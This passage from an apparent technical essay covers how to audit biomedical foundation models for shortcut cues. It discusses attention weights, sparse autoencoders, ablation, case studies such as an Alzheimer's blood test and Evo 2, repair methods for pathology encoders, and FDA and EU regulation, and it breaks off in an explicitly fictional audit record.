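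Many foundation models are transformers, which treat their input as a series of items, such as genes, and repeatedly mix information between them. For each item, a component called an attention head gives the other items attention weights that add up to 1, and combines the values they carry in those proportions. One gene's influence on another therefore depends on both its weight and the value it carries, although researchers often treat a high weight alone as a sign of influence. If gene B has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.09, while gene C, with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, contributes 1. The weights are also the same whichever output the auditor wants to explain.

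Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything on their own. A model can store more concepts than it has numbers, as long as only a few concepts occur at once, by giving each concept its own direction across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one for each layer of Geneformer, the single-cell model:

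1. Take the 1,152 numbers that represent one gene in one cell at that layer.
2. Multiply them by a learned table of weights to get 4,608 feature activations.
3. Keep the 32 largest and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the original 1,152 numbers from those 32, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.
5. After training, name each feature by looking at the genes that activate it most strongly.

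The method assumes that the model represents concepts as directions in its activations, and that the autoencoder's reconstruction keeps whatever matters for the prediction. Kendiukhov's autoencoders reproduced 77% to 85% of the variance, depending on the layer. A cue stored in the remainder would not appear among the features.

Ablation sets a feature to zero, runs the rest of the model and measures how the output changes. It is stronger evidence of reliance than the other three because it intervenes in the model. It assumes that the model still works normally with the feature at zero, a value the feature may never take on real data, and that nothing else in the model can compensate for its loss. In the redundant example above, the output stays at 1 when either input is removed and falls to 0 only when both are. An auditor should therefore ablate related features together as well as one at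 a time.

### Fragment length in an Alzheimer's blood test

The company Prima Mente pretrained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA marked with methylation, a chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. One use of the model is detecting Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A task head combines the embeddings of a person's fragments into one prediction. Prima Mente trained the head on 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the patients and controls were well matched for age and sex.

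Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), a joint study with Prima Mente, examines which signals this prediction depends on. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so both companies had a commercial interest in a positive result.

The researchers first trained probes on the embeddings of single fragments, which predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately and its position in the genome less well. To find out which of these signals the disease prediction relied on, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and applied gradient attribution to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

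The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's. An audit that started from a list of suspect cues could easily have left out fragment lengths.

The researchers also plotted the embeddings by fragment length and found a smooth U-shaped curve. They take its curvature as a sign that Pleiades represents certain lengths especially precisely. One of these is 167 DNA letters, the usual length of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packages it. But they describe the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so this evidence is hard to use.

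They then used the finding to build a classifier simple enough to read. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They resampled the training set 100 times, ran a selection procedure on each resample, and fitted a logistic regression to the 11 features chosen at least 90 times. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. The test set was 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate Oxford study of memory and ageing.

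| Inputs to the simple classifier | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With so few people, one patient can change the result noticeably. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.08. Fragment length probably predicts the diagnosis in OPTIMA, since its interval excludes 0.5, but there are too few data to establish that it predicts better than methylation.

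The simple classifier shows that fragment length carries information about the diagnosis, but that could be true even if Pleiades ignored length. The evidence that Pleiades relies on length comes from the gradient attribution. The study describes no ablation of the nine features. Setting them to zero and measuring the loss in AUROC would have tested this reliance directly.

### Whether blood handling could produce the same signal

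Fragment length is a worrying cue because it depends on what happens to a blood sample after collection. If a tube stands for hours before a technician separates the plasma, white blood cells break down and release much longer DNA fragments than usual. The type of tube, the extraction kit and the preparation for sequencing also affect the measured lengths. If patients gave blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre with its own laboratory, a model could separate the two groups by how long their tubes stood before processing.

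The main precaution in the Goodfire study was to replace each person's measurements with ranks. If the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and they stay the same if poor handling adds 10 to all three. But poor handling can affect some regions more than others. For example, DNA from white blood cells might raise the averages to 173, 167 and 172, which changes the ranks to 3, 1 and 2. Some of the 11 selected measures come from regions chosen for immune cells, so a change in them could reflect immune changes that are part of the disease or tubes that waited too long before processing.

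A quirk of the training cohort probably would not have carried over to OPTIMA, which differed in the participants' ages, the method of diagnosis and possibly the handling of samples. The classifier could still have relied on a difference between patients and volunteers that occurs in both cohorts, and the two studies may have had similar routines because both are from Oxford. The classifier also scored 0.51 on a separate Parkinson's dataset, which is evidence against it detecting a general signal of brain disease, and weak evidence against it detecting a general difference in how clinics and research centres handle blood.

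Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track a confounder. If the laboratories' handling records include the time from blood draw to separation, an auditor could check whether that time predicts the diagnosis and then reverse the link, as PhysioTRACE does for devices. A more direct test is to draw two tubes from the same person, process one immediately and the other after a day, and compare the classifier's scores. Both tubes have the same diagnosis, so any consistent difference comes from handling.

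### What the features of Evo 2 match

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes the Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. For Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several of the model's layers and focused on layer 26, where the features looked most interesting on first inspection. They found features active in protein-coding sequences, at the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and in stretches that code for particular protein shapes, such as helices. Another feature is active in prophages, viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA.

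The team used the F1 score to measure how well features match known annotations. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activity that falls inside annotated regions, with recall, the share of the annotated regions the feature finds. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. A high F1 shows that Evo 2 represents something close to the annotated concept, but not that it uses the feature to predict DNA. Steering could provide evidence of that. Researchers turn a feature up and check whether the DNA the model generates changes as expected, but Goodfire describes its steering experiments as preliminary.

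*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a study by an outside group, tested whether the prophage feature works on other genomes, using 80 bacterial genomes that contain 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active only in the prophages, but in others it had a noisy background or was active in unrelated places. After smoothing and filtering, it scored 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature did well for something found without labels, but the name "prophage feature" describes it better in some species than in others.

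Some of the models' apparent errors are probably real prophages missing from the reference list. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged as prophages but the list did not include, and judged 22 of them likely to be viral.

### How EVEE explains a variant

EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer, is a public website with predictions for 4.2 million human genetic variants. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how the company and the Mayo Clinic built it. One probe on Evo 2's embeddings predicts whether a variant causes disease, and it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 one-letter variants from the ClinVar database. A score this high can partly reflect which genes the variants are in. In the earlier example, a gene-only predictor reached 0.995. But the probe also transferred to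 laboratory measurements of many variants within single genes, including BRCA1 and TP53, which a gene-only predictor could not do.

The explanation comes from a separate process:

1. Train more probes on normal sequences to recognise known features such as splice sites (where the cell cuts and joins RNA), regulatory elements and protein domains.
2. Apply them to the sequence with and without the variant, and record how much each prediction changes. The result is a disruption profile.
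3. Give a language model the profile, the disease prediction and information about the gene, and have it write an explanation.

Another language model graded the explanations of 154 well-documented variants for coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written from the variant's basic data alone, so the profiles add useful biological information. But the grading did not test whether an explanation gives the reason for the prediction. The disease probe and the annotation probes use the same embeddings independently. Suppose the disease probe responds mainly to DNA that varies little between species, and a variant in such a stretch also breaks a splice site. "Disrupts splicing" would then be true of the variant but would not explain the probe's score.

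An auditor could test this by removing the splice-site direction from the embeddings. If the explanations are faithful, the disease score should fall more for variants with a splicing explanation than for equally high-scoring variants with other explanations. Goodfire notes that the annotation probes can find only known mechanisms, and suggests using sparse autoencoders to find others. If the disease probe used a shortcut, such as a quirk of how laboratories submit variants to ClinVar, the annotation probes would also miss it, and the language model would still write a plausible biological explanation.

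### Matching a concept and affecting the output

A feature can match a concept almost perfectly without affecting anything. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares a good sparse autoencoder with a deliberately degraded one on 22 known concepts. For each concept, the study ablated the best-matching feature and divided the effect on that concept by the effect on everything else. The median ratio was 169 for the good autoencoder and exactly zero for the degraded one. In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept appeared alone. The study matched features to concepts by direction alone, so this failure would have gone unnoticed without ablation. Across both autoencoders, better matches did tend to have more specific effects (correlation 0.66).

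Kendiukhov's work on single-cell models includes both kinds of evidence. To name the features, Kendiukhov checked the 20 genes that most strongly activate each one against five biological databases. Of Geneformer's 82,525 features, 52% matched at least one database entry, as did 31% of scGPT's 24,527. Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time. Ablating the median feature changed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes in its annotation as for other genes, and for six features the ratio was above 10.

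The test itself produces part of this specificity. A feature gets its name from the genes where it is most active, and setting it to zero directly changes the model's numbers only where it was active. A ratio above 1 is therefore likely even for a feature with no biological meaning. A better control would compare the named genes with other genes where the feature is equally active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, but this is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had not kept the original gene readings and gave every gene the same value instead.

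*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach from outputs to other features by ablating features at one layer and measuring the change in every feature at later layers. This maps how features affect each other, but the auditor still has to connect the map to a prediction.

A harder test is whether the features represent which genes each transcription factor (a protein that switches other genes on or off) controls. Kendiukhov used cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one of 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48. Retraining the autoencoder on more varied tissues raised this to 5, none of them among the original 3. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer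 itself is the limitation. That may be right, but the test was not very sensitive. It used 20 cells per gene, only about 2.5 features changed on average, and the database of known targets is far from complete.

### Attention and gene regulation

The developers of scGPT and Geneformer present attention weights as a way to discover which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) argues that the weights reflect co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active in the same cells, and contain no unique regulatory signal. Co-expressed genes need not regulate each other, since a third gene may control both.

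The main test was to predict which genes would change when researchers turned down another gene in a line of leukaemia cells. Geneformer's attention weights scored an AUROC of 0.704, and simple correlations between genes scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells scored 0.881, even though this ignores which gene the researchers turned down. As with the mean-response baseline, this works because some genes change easily in any experiment. A model using three such properties of each gene scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered that by 0.0004. When Kendiukhov planted regulatory links in simulated data, the same procedure detected them easily, with gains of about 0.5, so an insensitive test doesn't explain the null result.

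Attention can also look more informative than it is when it is compared only with correlation. In retinal cells, the gene properties alone scored 0.942, and adding attention raised the score by only 0.0001. Without that result, attention's clear lead over correlation (0.747 to 0.658) would suggest that it had captured regulation.

Kendiukhov also ablated the attention heads that best matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be due to chance, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Both changes are tiny, but the comparison with random heads is much more informative than reporting only that ablation had no effect. If the model relied on the top-matching heads for regulatory information, removing them should have lowered the score more than removing random ones.

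The final version, published in *BMC Genomics* in July as *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, has a narrower title and claim. It finds that attention adds nothing to gene-level features for predicting which genes change, but does contain some regulatory information. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, attention in Geneformer's late layers separated targets from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67. How much of this signal is co-expression depends on the control. In one analysis, 97% of it remained after removing similarity of expression between the two genes, while in another, about three quarters disappeared after removing the expression properties of each gene. Attention weights may therefore help a biologist choose experiments, but they are poor evidence that a model uses gene regulation to make its predictions.

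### Attribution where the right answer is known

Nobody has a complete map of gene regulation in real cells to compare an explanation with. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose full map they knew, with 128 genes, each controlled by 10 others. They trained scGPT with a second network, STATE, to predict the effect of changing any one gene, then used LRP to find which inputs each prediction relied on.

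Comparison with the complete map showed that the attributions contained some real regulatory information. The researchers compared the true network with 999 randomly rewired versions in which every gene kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. One set of LRP scores, which traced predictions back to a gene's activity in unaltered cells, matched the direct links in the true network better than those in any rewired version, though the match was modest.

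The result changed when the audit used only partial knowledge that a biologist might have, such as which of the six most affected genes were direct targets. The attributions still beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled experiments. Both controls seem reasonable, and an auditor who used only those would have reported that the model had learned regulation. But no set of scores did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The attributions had identified the genes that respond strongly, but had not separated direct targets from the rest.

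The team also examined how scGPT and Cell2Sentence identify cell types. Marker genes, which biologists use to recognise a cell type, ranked much higher by attribution than by activity alone. When the models had to distinguish 22 subtypes of blood cell, the markers ranked higher in correct predictions than in wrong ones. This is reasonable evidence that the models use the right genes. In Cell2Sentence, however, relevance was concentrated at the start of the input, where the most active genes are listed. The attribution map does not show whether the model uses those genes because they are informative or because they come first.

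Attribution was more useful as a warning of bad predictions. In the simulated experiments, predictions tended to be more accurate when a larger share of their total relevance came from the input identifying the changed gene (rank correlation 0.90, or 0.67 after adjusting for properties of the output). A low share suggests that the model makes much the same prediction whichever gene is changed.

### Image maps, sanity checks and OSCAR

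Radiologists and developers have examined attribution maps of medical images for years, usually one image at a time. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that explains what a network learned should change completely. Some did, including those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions most responsible for a prediction. Others, such as those from guided backpropagation, barely changed and mostly traced edges in the image. Such maps look convincing because doctors would expect a model to use the edges of organs.

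A method that passes this check may still miss shortcuts. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on planted cues, then tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know about it. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues without a visible outline, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use. Internal inspection can suggest unlisted cues, as it did for Pleiades, but a map that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model uses none.

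OSCAR compares models rather than examining single maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use three models: the model under test, a balanced model trained on data in which the diagnosis is unrelated to a recorded attribute such as sex, and a model trained to predict that attribute. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance in each image, and take each region's median rank over the test set to get one list of ranks per model.

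If the test model relies on sex, its list should resemble the sex model's. The two could also agree because both networks focus on the middle of the chest, so the method calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever each list shares with the balanced model's. Suppose the test and sex lists correlate at 0.80. If they correlate with the balanced list at 0.90 and 0.85, the partial correlation is only

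(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)] = 0.15

If both correlate with the balanced list at 0.30, it is 0.78, and most of the agreement needs another explanation.

The team built shortcuts into the training data. For chest X-rays, nearly all 10,000 training images with effusion came from women and nearly all without it from men, with only 25 exceptions of each kind. For brain scans, nearly all the Alzheimer's cases were men. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of X-ray network, 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and 0.89 for the brain scans. As the team added exceptions to the X-ray training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero, but the AUROC of a probe for sex hardly changed. On the first type of network, it was 0.924 with the strongest shortcut and 0.909 with balanced data, so here too, decodability was a poor measure of reliance.

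These experiments show that OSCAR responds to strong shortcuts known to be present. Its significance test probably makes results look more significant than they are, because it shuffles regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions actually have similar values, because Grad-CAM maps start as a coarse grid (7 × 7 in a standard network of the first type) and are then enlarged. The method needs roughly aligned images and a recorded attribute, so it cannot discover an attribute that nobody listed. It can show where in the image a recorded attribute is located, even if people cannot see it. In the X-rays, the contributing regions were spread widely, which the team tentatively links to shadows from breast tissue.

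### A minimum standard

Before reporting that a model relies on an internal feature, an auditor should have three kinds of evidence:

1. **Matched controls.** Compare the feature with others that are active about as often and as strongly, and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If the claim concerns a network of genes, compare it with rewired networks that keep each gene's number of links.
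2. **Ablation.** Remove the feature, and any group of features that could replace it, and measure the loss in performance on held-out data. Subtract the loss from removing the controls.
3. **Replication on new data.** Fix the feature, its interpretation and the smallest effect that would count, then test all of them on samples from elsewhere. Train the autoencoder again from a different random start, because a feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of training.

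For Pleiades, suppose that removing the nine length features lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.62, and removing nine matched features lowered it to 0.81. The specific loss would be the difference between those two results, 0.19, which would be good evidence that the model relies on length. The two-tube test would still be needed to tell whether length reflects the disease or how the blood was handled. A larger cohort is necessary in either case. By a standard approximation, measuring an AUROC of 0.78 to within 0.05 requires about 160 people with Alzheimer's and 160 without, compared with the 25 people in OPTIMA.

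## Repairing, restricting or rejecting the model

Once an auditor shows that a model relies on a forbidden cue, the developer can repair the model, restrict its use or abandon it. The choice depends mostly on whether the fault is in the data, the task head, the encoder or the claim.

| Option | When it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the data | Every source includes every diagnosis, but in different proportions | A few heavily weighted patients make the result imprecise, and unrecorded cues stay linked to the label |
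| Collect new data | A combination is missing, such as healthy patients from one hospital | The new data bring cues of their own |
| Refit the task head | The embedding also contains the biology | The next head, fitted on confounded data, brings the shortcut back |
| Fine-tune the encoder | The cue dominates the embedding, and many heads will use it | Biology disappears along with the cue, and every existing head needs refitting |
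| Remove a feature | Retraining is impractical, and the cue has a direction of its own | The removal damages whatever shares that direction |
| Narrow the claimed use | The model works under conditions that a user can check | Users ignore the limits or cannot tell when they have crossed them |
| Reject the model | Little performance remains once the cue is held constant | People may fall back on something worse |

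Rebalancing and refitting take little work and are usually done together, so they are worth trying first. They can also show that a model has little worth repairing, as with the binge-drinking model, which barely beat guessing without its main cue. Removing a feature is also quick, but it can lower performance more than the developer can accept, which is why PhysioTRACE rejected that remedy for one ECG model.

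*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) recommends restricting a model with explicit operational boundaries, such as mandatory physician review when the model's confidence is low. But low confidence is a poor safeguard against shortcuts, because a model that follows a strong cue is often confident and wrong. A limit based on something the user can check, such as the scanner or the type of tissue, is safer.

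### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

Two studies from 2026 tried to make pathology encoders record less about the laboratory. In July, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. The study also measured how closely the clusters in one encoder's embeddings of lymph node patches matched the medical centre and the presence of tumour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the match with centre fell from 0.46 to 0.01 and the match with tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The patches came from five centres, none of which had contributed to the fine-tuning data.

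Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% improvement in overall performance with no observed trade-off. The 43% is the average reduction in the encoders' summed ranks on three benchmarks, but the scores changed much less. The mean correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. One encoder, H0-mini, lost about a point on each of three patch-classification tests.

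*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the November study, reports that the July preprint did not explain how the fine-tuning works. As of September, the preprint gave neither the training objective nor the data. The November study describes its own method, SPECTRA, in full and applies it to seven encoders.

SPECTRA's training signal comes from PLISM, a public collection of 46 types of human tissue. Its makers stained neighbouring sections with 13 protocols and scanned each on seven scanners, which gave 91 images. The images are aligned, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them. Each training step works as follows:

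1. Pick two combinations of scanner and stain at random, and 900 locations.
2. Compare the embedding of one location under the first combination with the embeddings of all 900 under the second.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the same location becomes the closest match, and do this for every location in both directions.

All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so neither can help the encoder find the match. It has to use the tissue. In simplified form, the penalty is

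loss = −ln [ exp(*s*ₘ / 0.07) / Σ exp(*sⱼ* / 0.07) ]

where *s*ₘ is the similarity to the true match and the sum runs over all 900 candidates. If the true match has a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.6, the fraction is only 7% and the loss is 2.6. If the others drop to 0.2, the fraction is 96% and the loss 0.04. The method needs no diagnoses. It trains small sets of added weights, amounting to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters, and leaves the original weights frozen.

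The studies have five encoders in common, and their results on the robustness index are similar:

| Encoder | Before | July study | November study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Across SPECTRA's seven encoders, the index rose by 0.048 to 0.366, while the accuracy of nearest-neighbour tissue classification changed by only −0.005 to +0.003. The fine-tuning therefore brought together images of the same tissue from different centres without making the classes much easier or harder to tell apart. This helps if a head would otherwise have used the centre to make its predictions. On 38 whole-slide tasks from CPTAC, every encoder's average AUROC rose, by 0.009 to 0.038.

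But on TCGA-uniform, a benchmark built from TCGA slides, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. The SPECTRA team cannot tell whether the encoders stopped using the hospital as a shortcut or lost useful biological information. An auditor could find out by scoring the old and new versions on slides from a single hospital, where losing the shortcut should make no difference.

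### Detecting, correcting and re-evaluating

A single visible artefact calls for a more targeted repair. Pahde and colleagues describe a cycle for this, Reveal2Revise, which has four steps:

1. Reveal: cluster images or internal features by how the model uses them, and have an expert decide whether the unusual clusters are artefacts or rare but valid medicine.
2. Model: fit a direction in the embedding that separates images with the artefact from images without it. Rank the remaining images along that direction, check the highest by hand, correct their labels and fit the direction again.
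3. Revise: retrain the model to ignore the direction, or remove it.
4. Re-evaluate: test on clean images and on images with the artefact added to every class.

To measure the effect, the team added an artefact to one class in each of three datasets: a microscope's black outline in pictures of melanoma, a timestamp in endoscopy images showing disease, and extra brightness in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artefact.

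| Repair | Skin | Endoscopy | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.44 |
| Penalise use of the artefact's area in the image | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.97, 0.82 | – |
| Penalise use of the internal direction | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Always remove the direction | 0.82, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.76 |
| Remove it only when the artefact is present | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.76 |

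Fine-tuning with a penalty on the internal direction worked best. Removing the direction for every image needs no training, but it lowered accuracy on clean endoscopy images by 14 points, and the model then did better on images with the timestamp than on images without it. Removing the direction only for images that contain the artefact avoided such losses, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage.

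Even after the best repair, the model scored 10 points lower on skin images with the outline than on clean ones. The reveal step can also miss the worst artefacts, such as the timestamp, because a cue that dominates a class does not stand out as unusual.

### Testing the repair on other cues and other data

A repair usually looks good on the measure used to tune it. SPECTRA's developers used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training, and they say its rise is therefore not an independent finding. A lucky choice of stopping point cannot explain the whole rise, since the index differed by at most 0.007 between two pilot runs. The CPTAC results are better evidence of usefulness because the developers did not use them to decide when to stop.

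A repaired model can also switch to another cue. In the two-hospital example, suppose both the stain and the image compression reveal the hospital, and the developer makes the model insensitive to stain. Re-staining the slides no longer changes the output, but if the model now identifies the hospital by compression, its AUROC still falls to 0.20 when the disease rates are swapped. The re-test therefore has to reverse the link between hospital and disease, whichever cue reveals the hospital.

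New data matter for the same reason. SPECTRA's developers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. On these, the fine-tuned encoders picked the right location from 256 candidates at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% to 93% across stains. However, the locations had appeared in training and all the tissue came from one institution, so the test covers new scanners and stains but not new patients.

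A re-test should therefore cover:

- the repaired cue, on patients who played no part in tuning the repair;
- the other cues on the original list, especially those that tend to occur with the repaired one;
- ordinary performance in each group of patients, and not only the gap between groups that a remedy such as FAIR-Path narrows;
- calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the disease;
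- at least one hospital or laboratory whose data nobody has opened until then.

Repairing a model can worsen its calibration, as happened in four of SPECTRA's seven encoders, so a threshold set before the repair may no longer flag the intended patients. If the model fails on data from the held-out hospital and the developer tries again, the next version needs to be tested on data from another hospital that has not yet been used.

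### Whether reasons matter if outcomes are good

Some people doubt that a model that has proved itself in practice needs any of this. In a 2019 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has always relied on things that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it acts. They have also used confident theories to justify treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation.

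Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They argued that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's individual decisions. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what in that area mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead of such explanations, which they would keep as a tool for developers and auditors.

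Much of the evidence on rationales and attribution maps supports Ghassemi and colleagues, but an audit does not need the model's explanations. Swapping an X-ray or reversing a link tests the model's behaviour, as validation does, but under conditions chosen to separate the biology from the cue.

The main objection to the case for black boxes is that validation covers only the conditions sampled. If a model fails at one hospital in ten, a study at ten randomly chosen hospitals has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing every hospital where it fails. Zhu and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic. It had promising retrospective results, but when others tested it in practice, it missed many cases and raised too many false alarms. Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures largely to training on historical billing codes, which are a poor guide to when sepsis begins.

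London could fairly answer that the sepsis model needed better validation, not an explanation. But the comparison with aspirin has a weakness. A drug acts through the human body, which is much the same in every hospital. A model that relies on a stain depends on which supplier the laboratory buys from, and that can change the week after the study ends. Knowing what the model relies on helps people identify which changes to watch for.

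How much the reasons matter depends on how soon errors come to light and on what people do with the output:

- Triage. Good outcomes are nearly enough if a laboratory confirms every positive result and also tests a random sample of patients with low scores.
- Replacing a molecular test. The reasons matter even if accuracy holds up everywhere, since a model that mistakes MSI for a BRAF mutation could score equally well in every hospital.
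- Choosing a drug target. A gene can predict a disease well because the disease switches it on, in which case blocking the gene may do nothing. The outcome that would settle the matter is a clinical trial years later, so the developer needs evidence about causes first.
- Claiming a discovery. Here the reason is the claim. If blood handling explains the fragment lengths in the Alzheimer's study, there is no biomarker, however well the classifier scores.

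A well-validated black box seems acceptable to me for the first use, but only as long as monitoring continues, and it isn't enough for the other three.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a seven-step framework for assessing AI models used in drug development. The developer defines the question, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The context of use describes what the model does and what other evidence will inform the decision, much like the claim at the start of an audit.

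A model's risk depends on how much it influences a decision and how serious the consequences would be if that decision were wrong. In one of FDA's examples, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks how full vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could still cause harm, but the model has less influence, so the risk is medium. Riskier models need stricter tests and fuller documentation.

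The FDA's framework defines credibility as trust in a model's performance in its context of use, so strong validation could satisfy it without a full account of which cues the model uses. The framework is non-binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in late July 2026. It excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the choice of a drug target.

FDA's separate guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was also still a draft in July 2026. FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its device agenda, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's device priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA has, however, finalized *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan lets a manufacturer agree certain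 changes with FDA in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A manufacturer that expects to refit a head could include that repair in the plan.

In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that proposes assessing devices built on generative models somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not even draft guidance. It also notes that many such devices use another company's foundation model, and that the device manufacturer may not know what data that model was trained on.

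FDA comes closest to asking about reasons in a March 2026 draft on alternatives to animal testing. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* explains that one of the draft's four considerations is whether the mechanisms in a model correspond to the relevant human biology. A rule issued in September would explicitly count computer models among nonclinical tests. It is due to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead FDA to withdraw it. The joint principles that FDA and the European Medicines Agency published in January 2026 also call for a clear context of use, but they are voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

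The EU AI Act is binding and has been in force since August 2024. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Manufacturers must examine their data for biases, use data that suit the intended setting, state the system's accuracy and known limits, and make human oversight possible. Models built solely for scientific research are exempt. The Act as passed applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, so the date may have changed.

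### A fictional audit record

An audit record should fit on about one page and include the tests nobody ran. The model, hospitals and numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Model | Fictus-CRC 1.0: frozen slide encoder with a linear task head |
| Claim | Detects MSI in colorectal cancer well enough to replace the molecular test |
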